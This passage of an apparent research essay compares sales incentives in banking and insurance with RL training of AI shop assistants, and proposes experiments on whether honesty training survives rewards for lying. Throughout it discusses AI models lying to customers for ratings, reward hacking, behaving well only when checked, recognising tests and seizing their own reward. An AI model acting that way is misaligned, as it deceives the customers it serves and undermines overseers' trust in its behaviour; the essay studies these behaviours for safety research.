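Neither account explains why the preference for certain cheeses lasted when the preference for American companies didn't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this might help explain such cases.

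It is also unclear how much the order of the stages matters. Models produced motivated reasoning both when they learned the constitution before the opposing behaviour and when they saw it only afterwards, but none of these studies tried the same two kinds of training in both orders on one model. None of them trained a reliably honest assistant on thumbs-ups from people it could mislead. Their opposing rewards were also unusually strong. In the experiment on harmful requests, harmful answers earned reward on half of the prompts in each training step, and in the other experiment every coding task allowed cheating. A real shop's thumbs-ups would reward lies in far fewer conversations, which should slow the loss of honesty, but the shop might keep training on that feedback for years.

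## Do professional ethics hold up against sales incentives, and does the comparison carry over to AI?

Bankers, insurance agents and financial advisers learn rules of professional conduct, but many of them earn more when they ignore those rules. The evidence suggests that when sales incentives are strong and professional norms are weak, people often follow the incentives. Only part of this evidence applies to AI, because a reward changes a model differently from the way a commission changes a person's behaviour.

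### Paying for half of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer can measure only part of what it wants. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may spend more time teaching the skills tested and less time encouraging curiosity or clear writing. Some may cheat, like the South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own rating.

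Suppose the shop employs a human seller, who puts effort s into closing sales and effort a into giving suitable advice. The shop can measure sales and pays a commission b for them. It can't measure the quality of the advice, but the seller has a professional motive of strength m to advise customers well. The seller chooses s and a to maximise

b × s + m × a − ½(s² + a²) − ½sa.

The squared terms mean that extra effort becomes more and more tiring. The last term means that effort on one task also makes the other more tiring. At the seller's best choice, a little more of either kind of effort costs exactly as much as it brings in:

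b = s + 0.5a and m = a + 0.5s.

Solving these for the advice gives

a = (m − 0.5b) ÷ 0.75.

| Professional motive m | Commission b | Sales effort | Advice effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

(The formula doesn't apply to the top row, because sales effort can't fall below zero.)

In the first four rows, the seller's concern for customers stays the same, but the seller stops giving advice because selling becomes more worth the effort. The more principled seller in the last row still gives good advice at b = 2 but would stop at b = 3.

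These results assume that selling and advising compete. If studying the products made both easier, the last term could change sign, and a higher commission would then improve the advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom find the same for teachers, where rewarding test scores makes more sense if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach children to think.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a case in which effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Any commission on the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one, so the best contract can be a fixed wage even when the employer can measure the first task well. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder chasing the bonus might neglect details that the owner can't easily specify or check. But a fixed wage works only if people will do some good work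 without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume.

The false answer about the boots fits this model only loosely, because lying takes hardly any effort. It is closer to a case in a footnote, where an employee can manipulate the measure itself. In that case, too, the employer may do better with weaker incentives.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had ethics training and a 2012 statement of values that said, "We start with what the customer needs". It also gave its branches sales targets that kept rising. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank later admitted that sales goals and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to break the law. They forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' consent and sold people products they didn't need.

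In the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), Wells Fargo's independent directors examined the causes of the misconduct. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and read 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over misconduct. The bonuses were fairly small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who had cheated mentioned pressure to meet the targets much more often than the bonuses. Many feared criticism or dismissal if they fell short, so b in the model has to include more than money.

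| | Earlier | At its worst | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (2007) | 1,469 (2013) | 958 (2016) |
| Dismissals and resignations over it per quarter | 61 (2007) | 447 (2013) | 162 (2016) |
| New accounts that received a real deposit | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% (2016) |

Ethics training didn't solve the problem. In 2002 the bank set up a task force that introduced training and certification in honest selling and adjusted some bonus plans. But cases of employees manipulating their sales figures rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The directors concluded that the bank had to abandon its sales goals, which it did in 2016.

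Checks on quality led some employees to cheat in new ways. When the bank began checking whether customers put money into their new accounts, some moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look active. Others replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that nobody could survey them. The filtered booking assistant also switched tactics.

This wasn't a controlled experiment. More scrutiny produces more allegations, and from 2013 the bank both slowed the growth of its targets and monitored its staff more closely, so either change could explain the improvement. The case is also weak evidence on whether pressure weakens well-established ethics, because many branch employees were inexperienced and staff turnover was at least 30% in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015.

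The figures also can't tell us how many employees stayed honest. The bank dismissed about 1% of its branch-banking workforce each year for sales misconduct, and its chief executive took this as a sign that nearly everyone else behaved well. But the figure included only the employees the bank had caught. Some senior regional managers did object to the targets repeatedly, with little success.

Wells Fargo often promoted people for their sales, which can lower ethical standards even if nobody's ethics change. At b = 2, the seller with the weaker professional motive puts 2 units of effort into sales, while the more principled one puts in 1.67. A company that promotes whoever sells more will tend to choose the less principled seller, who then trains others. At the bank, dishonest techniques spread between branches as employees moved.

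### Sending in mystery shoppers

Audits can test advice more directly. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) trained people to pose as customers and visit life insurance agents in India. They focused on term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings. A term policy plus a separate savings account can be worth over six times as much to the customer as a whole life policy, but whole life policies pay the agent far more commission.

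The researchers randomly varied what the customers said. Some asked for affordable cover for their families, which made term insurance the right choice, while others said they lacked the discipline to save. Each customer also claimed to have heard that either term or whole life insurance was good, and this varied independently of their stated need. Among customers who needed term insurance, 5% were advised to buy only term and 74% to buy only whole life.

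The agents responded to customers' beliefs about as strongly as to their needs. Needing term insurance made an agent 12 percentage points more likely to include it in the recommendation, and having heard that it was good made an agent 10 points more likely to do so. Agents went along with mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues think contradicting a customer may be a bad way to close a sale. An assistant trained on thumbs-ups faces a similar choice about whether to correct a customer who says they have already told their wife the boots are waterproof.

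Two possible remedies, disclosure and competition, had mixed results. In July 2010, India's regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one type of investment-linked policy. Agents then recommended that type much less, but shifted to whole life policies, whose commissions were higher and still undisclosed. Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when customers who needed it but favored whole life said their information came from a rival agent rather than a friend. Across all customers, however, mentioning a rival made no clear difference to whether agents included term insurance.

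All the agents earned commissions, so the study can't show what the same people would have recommended on a salary. Their limited knowledge of the products may also explain some of the bad advice. In the published version of the paper, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) added a survey of agents and attributed the poor advice partly to this. The shop's assistant could likewise be wrong about the boots because its product information is wrong, and changing the reward wouldn't fix that.

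American advisers did little better in *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012). Mystery shoppers showed them portfolios, some sensible and some reflecting common mistakes. Advisers failed to correct the mistakes, often reinforced the ones that were profitable for them, and steered even clients with good, cheap portfolios towards funds with higher fees. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reports that in more than 250 visits around Boston, advisers encouraged index funds, which are cheap and follow the whole market, in only 7.5% of sessions and pushed hard for funds whose managers pick investments in half.

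Some of these advisers had a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. The Center for Retirement Research's *Poor Insurance Advice in India* contrasts this with the weaker suitability standard then applied to American brokers, who needed only a reasonable basis to believe a product suited the client. Schoar reports that the advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice. She doesn't say how much better, and the duty wasn't randomly assigned, so advisers who accept it may already be more conscientious or may earn their money differently. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of a professional norm from that of the law or the adviser's pay.

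### Does thinking about work make bankers dishonest?

In 2014, the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tried to isolate the effect of professional norms by keeping the payment the same and changing what people were thinking about. Bank employees tossed a coin ten times and reported the results themselves, for a chance to earn up to $200. Beforehand, some answered questions about their jobs and the others about unrelated matters (Chicago Booth Review, 2015).

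Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, because even an honest person has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more winning tosses out of ten. But a large group of honest people should win about half of their tosses, so if a group's average is much higher, some of its members are lying.

Among 128 employees of one large international bank, those asked questions unrelated to work were honest on average, while those asked about their jobs claimed too many wins. A smaller test with 80 employees of other banks had a similar result, but job questions made no difference among more than 350 people outside banking, according to CBS News' *Banking industry culture fosters cheating*. The researchers concluded that banking culture weakens honesty, and suggested that bankers take an honesty oath like the one doctors take. But Stöckl (2015) argued in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*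 that the data didn't necessarily mean the bankers' culture was dishonest.

Later researchers didn't find the effect elsewhere. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) used the same task with 1,282 people from five populations, including 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia Pacific region. Some participants were dishonest, but thinking about work didn't significantly increase dishonesty. Maurer also failed to confirm the original result in a small sample of German cooperative banks.

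The banks that took part may have been unusual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to participate. That is plausible, but it means the 2014 result can't support a general claim about bankers. At most, it suggests that some workplaces make people less honest when they think about their jobs.

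If the original effect was real at that bank, it resembles what shard theory predicts, because two randomly chosen groups of colleagues behaved differently when thinking about different parts of their lives. Both groups could earn the same money by lying, so the result doesn't show how norms fare against sales incentives.

### A commission and a training reward

A human seller can respond to a commission before earning any of it. If a shop announces a bonus for selling leaky boots, the seller can start recommending them the same day. An assistant trained with policy gradient methods usually has to give a false answer before the reward can reinforce it, whether or not the assistant wants the reward. It also can't refuse a training update the way a seller can turn down a bonus and stay as honest as before.

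The difference matters most when the incentive ends. In the multitask model, cutting the commission from 2 to 0 restores advice from 0 to 1, because the seller's professional motive never changed. The model leaves out lasting habits, though real sellers surely form some. But in the two-reply calculation, making the rewards equal left the habit of manipulating 70% of the time unchanged. The recovery at Wells Fargo after its targets eased is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the shop stopped counting thumbs-ups and did nothing else.

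Character training also differs from a professional motive. In the multitask model, the seller's professional motive, m, affects every choice, so a moderate commission leads to a stable compromise. Halving the commission from 2 to 1 permanently restores two-thirds of a unit of advice effort. Character training mainly sets how often the assistant lies at the start. If nothing else holds that rate down, halving the extra reward for lying only delays the rise in lying.

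Developers can counter an assistant's drift throughout training by penalizing movement away from its starting policy or by continuing to reward honesty. This fits the finding that trained rules against harm eroded more slowly when training continued to reward adherence to the constitution. It is also a reason to distrust the simplest version of the comparison, in which a well-trained assistant resists bad incentives because a well-trained doctor does. The doctor's ethics continue to affect each decision, and colleagues, licensing boards and courts support them.

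Someone who hates pushing products can avoid sales jobs or quit, and an employer can turn down applicants it doesn't trust. These choices affect who ends up selling, which is one reason we can't infer from insurance agents' behaviour how commissions would affect an average person. An AI assistant can't leave for a more honest employer, but developers choose which version to launch. Choosing by users' thumbs-up ratings would have the same drawback as promoting salespeople by their sales.

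Fines and dismissal deter people because they can imagine being caught, whereas a training penalty affects a model mainly through the behaviour that is detected and penalised. A model is more like a person in this respect if it reasons about how its developers will grade it, as o3 increasingly did during its training. Such a model might change its behaviour as soon as it learned of a new penalty, as a seller would. It might also behave well only where it expected someone to check. The economics of incentives may therefore become a better guide to AI if training produces more models that seek reward in this way.

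In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract that can't cover every situation. Law and social norms fill many of the gaps in an employment contract. A seller whose contract mentions only commission still knows that customers and courts expect the truth about the product. A reward function has no such background, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply the norms that people take for granted. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about those norms. But the Wells Fargo employees who opened fake accounts to meet sales targets knew the norms too, which suggests that knowing a norm isn't enough when breaking it is repeatedly rewarded.

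The part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that carries over best doesn't depend on human psychology. If the shop rewards only what it can measure, any process that raises the measured quantity may worsen the things the shop can't measure. One of their remedies may also carry over. They recommend that an employer with two workers give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The shop could have one model, never trained on customers' ratings, state the facts about each product, and a second model, trained on ratings, handle greetings and delivery times. This would work only if the second model couldn't reword the facts, since it could otherwise easily turn "they leak in steady rain" into "hikers love them".

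The shop would also lose a safeguard that human workforces provide. Sellers differ in how much pressure they will tolerate, and a few may report what the others are doing. At Wells Fargo, some managers objected to the sales targets, and newspaper articles in 2013 brought the misconduct to public attention. If the shop uses one model for every conversation, a bad habit can reach all its customers at once, and there is no colleague with stronger principles to notice it.

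## Which experiments would tell the two accounts apart?

Researchers can change an AI model's reward and its earlier training separately, which is hard to do with a human seller's pay and ethics. They learn most from situations in which the two accounts predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Objective-centred prediction | Disposition-centred prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train an honest character, then reward manipulation | Honesty delays manipulation but eventually gives way | Well-established honesty has a fair chance of lasting, especially outside the rewarded conversations |
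| Training data contain manipulation, but later rewards don't favour it | Manipulation fades or stays rare | Manipulation continues and may spread |
| The model gets a new kind of chance to manipulate, which training never rewarded | It manipulates if that would raise the score | It manipulates if the situation resembles ones where training strengthened manipulation |
| The model comes to believe that different behaviour earns reward | Its behaviour follows the new belief | Its behaviour changes little |
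| Training continues for much longer | Models with different starting points become alike | The differences last |
| Developers remove the reward late | Manipulation declines as training continues | Manipulation lasts until other training changes it |

The prediction about beliefs follows only from a strong version of the objective-centred account, in which training makes the model pursue reward. Someone who thinks that training only reinforces rewarded habits wouldn't expect a new belief to change the model's behaviour much.

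In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on mild examples of reward hacking also hacked when doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. This fits the disposition-centred account, but a defender of the objective-centred account can reply that imitation training has its own objective, which favours reproducing the examples. A better test would be to train a model on examples of manipulation, then give it a long period of RL in which manipulation earns no more reward than honesty.

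### Why most evaluations fit both accounts

Both accounts predict that a model rewarded for exploiting gullible users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, will learn to exploit them. They also both predict that a model given honesty training and rewarded for honesty will behave honestly.

A single test is a poor measure of a disposition. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, somewhat more than the 15–21% expected by chance. The tests therefore have something in common, but a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another.

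The length of training can also decide which account appears to win. Suppose the false answer about the boots earns 0.4 more than the truth, and honesty training cuts its starting rate from 1% to 0.1%. With η as the learning rate, the two-reply calculation gives these rates of lying:

| Training steps | Without honesty training | With honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| 200/η | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000/η | 99.6% | 0.2% |
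| 4,000/η | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000/η steps would think honesty training had worked, while one who continued to 4,000/η would think it had failed.

Real experiments face the same problem. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. The researchers couldn't produce high rates of hacking in any run they could feasibly study, unless they prompted the models to look for hacks. That doesn't refute a claim about what unlimited training would do, and no experiment could refute a claim about "enough" training unless the amount is specified. Anyone making such a claim should state the number of steps, the reward difference and the starting rate before the run begins.

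### A two-by-two experiment

A suitable experiment would cross two factors, whether manipulation earns extra reward and whether the model has had honesty training. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. **Make two versions of one base model.** One gets honesty training, and the other gets the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as writing style. The honesty training leaves out shopping, so any effect on answers about boots must come from generalisation.
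2. **Train copies of both versions under two reward schemes.** In one scheme, simulated customers' ratings give a false answer 0.4 more than an honest one. In the other, the researchers give each false answer the score that an honest answer would have earned. They don't give honest answers extra reward, because that would be another form of honesty training.
3. **Measure lying throughout,** both on questions like those in training and on tests kept out of training.
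4. **Change the rewards** in the models that have learned to lie, and see how quickly they stop.

The researchers should repeat each of the four combinations several times, because results can vary a lot between runs.

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide a precedent for leaving out a whole subject. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with health conversations that rewarded good traits. The model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

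The most informative combination is an honesty-trained model that gets more reward for lying. The main measure is the *time to onset*, the number of training steps before the model lies in, say, 10% of conversations. If the model starts out lying in 1% of conversations without honesty training and 0.1% with it, the two-reply calculation predicts onset after about 240/η and 2,500/η steps respectively. A tenfold delay would suggest that honesty training had only made lies rarer at the start. A hundredfold delay would suggest that it had also made the model harder to corrupt, perhaps because rewarding one lie no longer made other lies more likely. A twofold delay would mean that the model became dishonest faster than its starting rate of lying predicted, as happened with the rule against harm in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment.

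Researchers should also count the lies that earn reward during training. If a model never tries lying, its continued honesty is no evidence of how it would respond to a reward for lying.

The held-out tests should range from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. They might include a question about a leaky tent, a chance to hide a failed order, and a chance to keep a lonely customer talking by making them feel guilty about leaving. In another test, the customer could check the answer before rating it, so a lie wouldn't earn the assistant a thumbs-up. An assistant that pursued ratings should tell the truth in that test, while one with a general habit of reassuring people might still lie.

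For the reversal phase, the researchers would wait until a model lied in 70% of conversations and then make three copies. One would continue as before, another would earn the same for lies as for the truth, and the last would earn more for the truth. Every reversal should start at the same rate of lying because the starting rate affects how long recovery takes. With the two original rewards swapped, the calculation gives about 280/η steps to bring lying from 70% down to 1%, but about 540/η from 99%. A much faster recovery than this would suggest that the model was pursuing reward. Redwood Research expects such models to need very little retraining, because they mainly have to learn what now earns reward.

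If the honesty-trained model still rarely lied at the end of the planned run, even though it had earned extra reward for many lies, that would count against the objective-centred account. If lying did not decrease after the rewards became equal, that would also count against the prediction that manipulation declines once it no longer earns extra reward.

Two results would count against the disposition-centred account. The first is that both versions, after learning to lie about boots, lie equally often in the most distant tests. The second is that a model starts manipulating people wherever this would raise its score, in ways unlike anything training had strengthened.

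### Existing training experiments

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes closest to this design. Its customer-service agents handle 112 cases, such as one in which a customer is entitled to a card refund but the company would rather give store credit. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score only the cases it gets right, so they don't mistake ignorance for lying. They gave 18 models a private incentive to deny customers what they were owed, but didn't instruct them to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the scored cases.

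The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on selected examples of its own conversations. Before training, it lied in 51% of cases where it had an incentive to. The rate was 52% after training on conversations that ended as the company wanted, and 40% after training on conversations in which customers got what they were owed.

The comparison was uneven, so this result is weaker evidence for dispositions than it may appear. Only 10% of the original model's conversations had ended as the company wanted, compared with 49% that gave customers their due, so there were fewer examples of the first kind to learn from. The RL version ran for only 50 steps and moved the rate by about two points in either direction. The study also didn't test the most important combination, which is training a model to be honest and then rewarding it for lying.

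A two-by-two experiment should record whether customers believe the model's lies as well as how often it lies. When the researchers selected training conversations by whether the model had lied, the success rate of its later lies in conversations with no incentive to lie rose from 41% to about 77%. This happened whether they had selected for lying or for honesty.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether a reward would override a disposition that came from a prompt. The researchers told a model to give wrong final answers, then trained it with RL. Its accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as that of models without the instruction. In the version without an opposing debater, the model learned to ignore the instruction in about 20% of the training steps. But a critic model told to misbehave kept inventing errors in the other model's work when it was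 paired with a weak judge, because the judge accepted them. Both results fit the objective-centred account, though an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a trained character.

### Is there a general tendency to manipulate?

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how strong the incentives were, and how much manipulation would help. In the sales task, for example, a seller answered five factual questions about a product, and in the hardest version an honest answer would lose the sale.

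A model that manipulated a lot in one task often didn't in another. Across the first five tasks, the models' rankings on one task and another had an average correlation of 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate task was the least manipulative in the sales task. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models don't have a stable tendency to manipulate. With only six models, however, rankings on two unrelated tasks can easily have a correlation of 0.4 by chance, so the result is better evidence against a strong general tendency than against a weak one. It is also compatible with shard theory, according to which a model's tendencies depend on the situation.

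Incentives had the most effect when they changed the payoffs. In the bargaining task, a model could win a larger share by overstating how much it valued the goods, but some versions penalized this. When the penalty was so large that lying could never leave a model better off, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

In four other tasks, the incentive only restated a goal in words, for instance by telling the model how its performance would be measured. These verbal incentives had little effect on average, as Zaman and colleagues had predicted for the sixth task before running it. Their term for such incentives, "inert", is too strong for some models. In the sixth task, a model sorted a user's email under pressure to hide messages on certain topics. The verbal incentive affected Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 about as much as the instructions on whether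 to manipulate did.

These incentives all appeared in prompts, so the study shows how models respond to payoffs described to them. The reasoning models behaved like human sellers who stop lying when it becomes too costly. The study doesn't test what happens when training repeatedly rewards lying.

### Changing what a model believes about reward

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what models believed about their graders. Describing the grader in a prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may treat such a description as a test. In one example, a model sided with the user against the grader described in the prompt because it thought the real grader would reward that.

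Documents about only one party's wishes didn't work either. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers solved this by giving the parties opposite preferences in the same set of documents.

The late o3 checkpoint was more sensitive to the grader in both the promise test and a task about falsifying regulatory reports. These results support the strong version of the objective-centred account, at least for this model before safety training.

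If behaviour didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task. The method also wrongly indicated, in three of four sets of tasks, that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

Anthropic tried a more direct approach with Claude Fable 5, according to a system card quoted in the online discussion of Højmark and colleagues' study. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked. This reduced some habits that graders reward, mostly stylistic ones, but caused no serious increase in misbehaviour. In those tests, the model's good behaviour apparently didn't depend on expecting a grade.

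One of the researchers behind the document method thinks it could also measure sycophancy. The shop could train one copy of its assistant on documents saying the grader rewards customer satisfaction while the shop's owner wants accuracy, and another copy on documents that swap the two. If the first copy lied about the boots much more often, that would suggest the assistant's honesty depends on what it thinks earns reward.

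### Honest tests

Honest tests change a model's incentives by truthfully offering it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. In a version that Redwood Research describes, developers give the model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

A pure reward-seeker would accept the offer. A model that mainly wants to stay in use would refuse, but so would an honest assistant, because it doesn't want to do harm, and one that misleads customers out of habit may have no interest in the offer. Accepting is therefore much more informative than refusing, which wouldn't show that the shop's assistant was honest about boots. If ordinary RL regularly produced models that took reward when it came without any useful task, this would contradict Turner's prediction that such training won't spontaneously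 produce reward optimisers.

The test also depends on the model believing the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to misbehave again. Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to trust them, but isn't confident that either would work. It also suggests reserving part of the prompt for descriptions of the reward that are always true.

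This conflicts with the document method, which makes models believe false things about their graders. If developers use that method often and later models learn about it, those models may have good reason to doubt a true offer.

*Making deals with AIs* describes the related idea of compensating misaligned AIs for revealing that they are misaligned. Some proposals rely on promises of compensation in the distant future, but this experiment uses short-term rewards.

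### Simulated customers, recognisable tests and small models

Lying can bring more or less reward with simulated customers than with real ones. In the customer-service study, agents lied at about the same rate however much customers trusted them at first. But among the 11 models that lied fairly often, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. If successful lies led to thumbs-ups, the choice of simulated customers could determine whether training taught the model to lie. Researchers should therefore base the simulated ratings on a sample of real ratings and report how much lying increased the reward.

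Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it, which Zaman and colleagues didn't measure. In a two-by-two experiment, honesty training could look more effective than it is if it also taught the model what a test of honesty looks like. Using real customers' questions in the held-out tests would make the tests harder to recognise. The researchers could also train some copies of the model on documents saying that nobody grades such conversations, and check whether those copies lied more.

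Small models use little enough compute for repeated runs, but they may lack the knowledge or skill that an experiment requires. Llama-3.1-8B passed only about 70% of the checks on what customers were owed, compared with at least 96% for Qwen3.5-27B. A small model may also never discover a deception that takes 20 conversations, however much reward it would earn. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether honesty lasts for more or fewer training steps as models become more capable.
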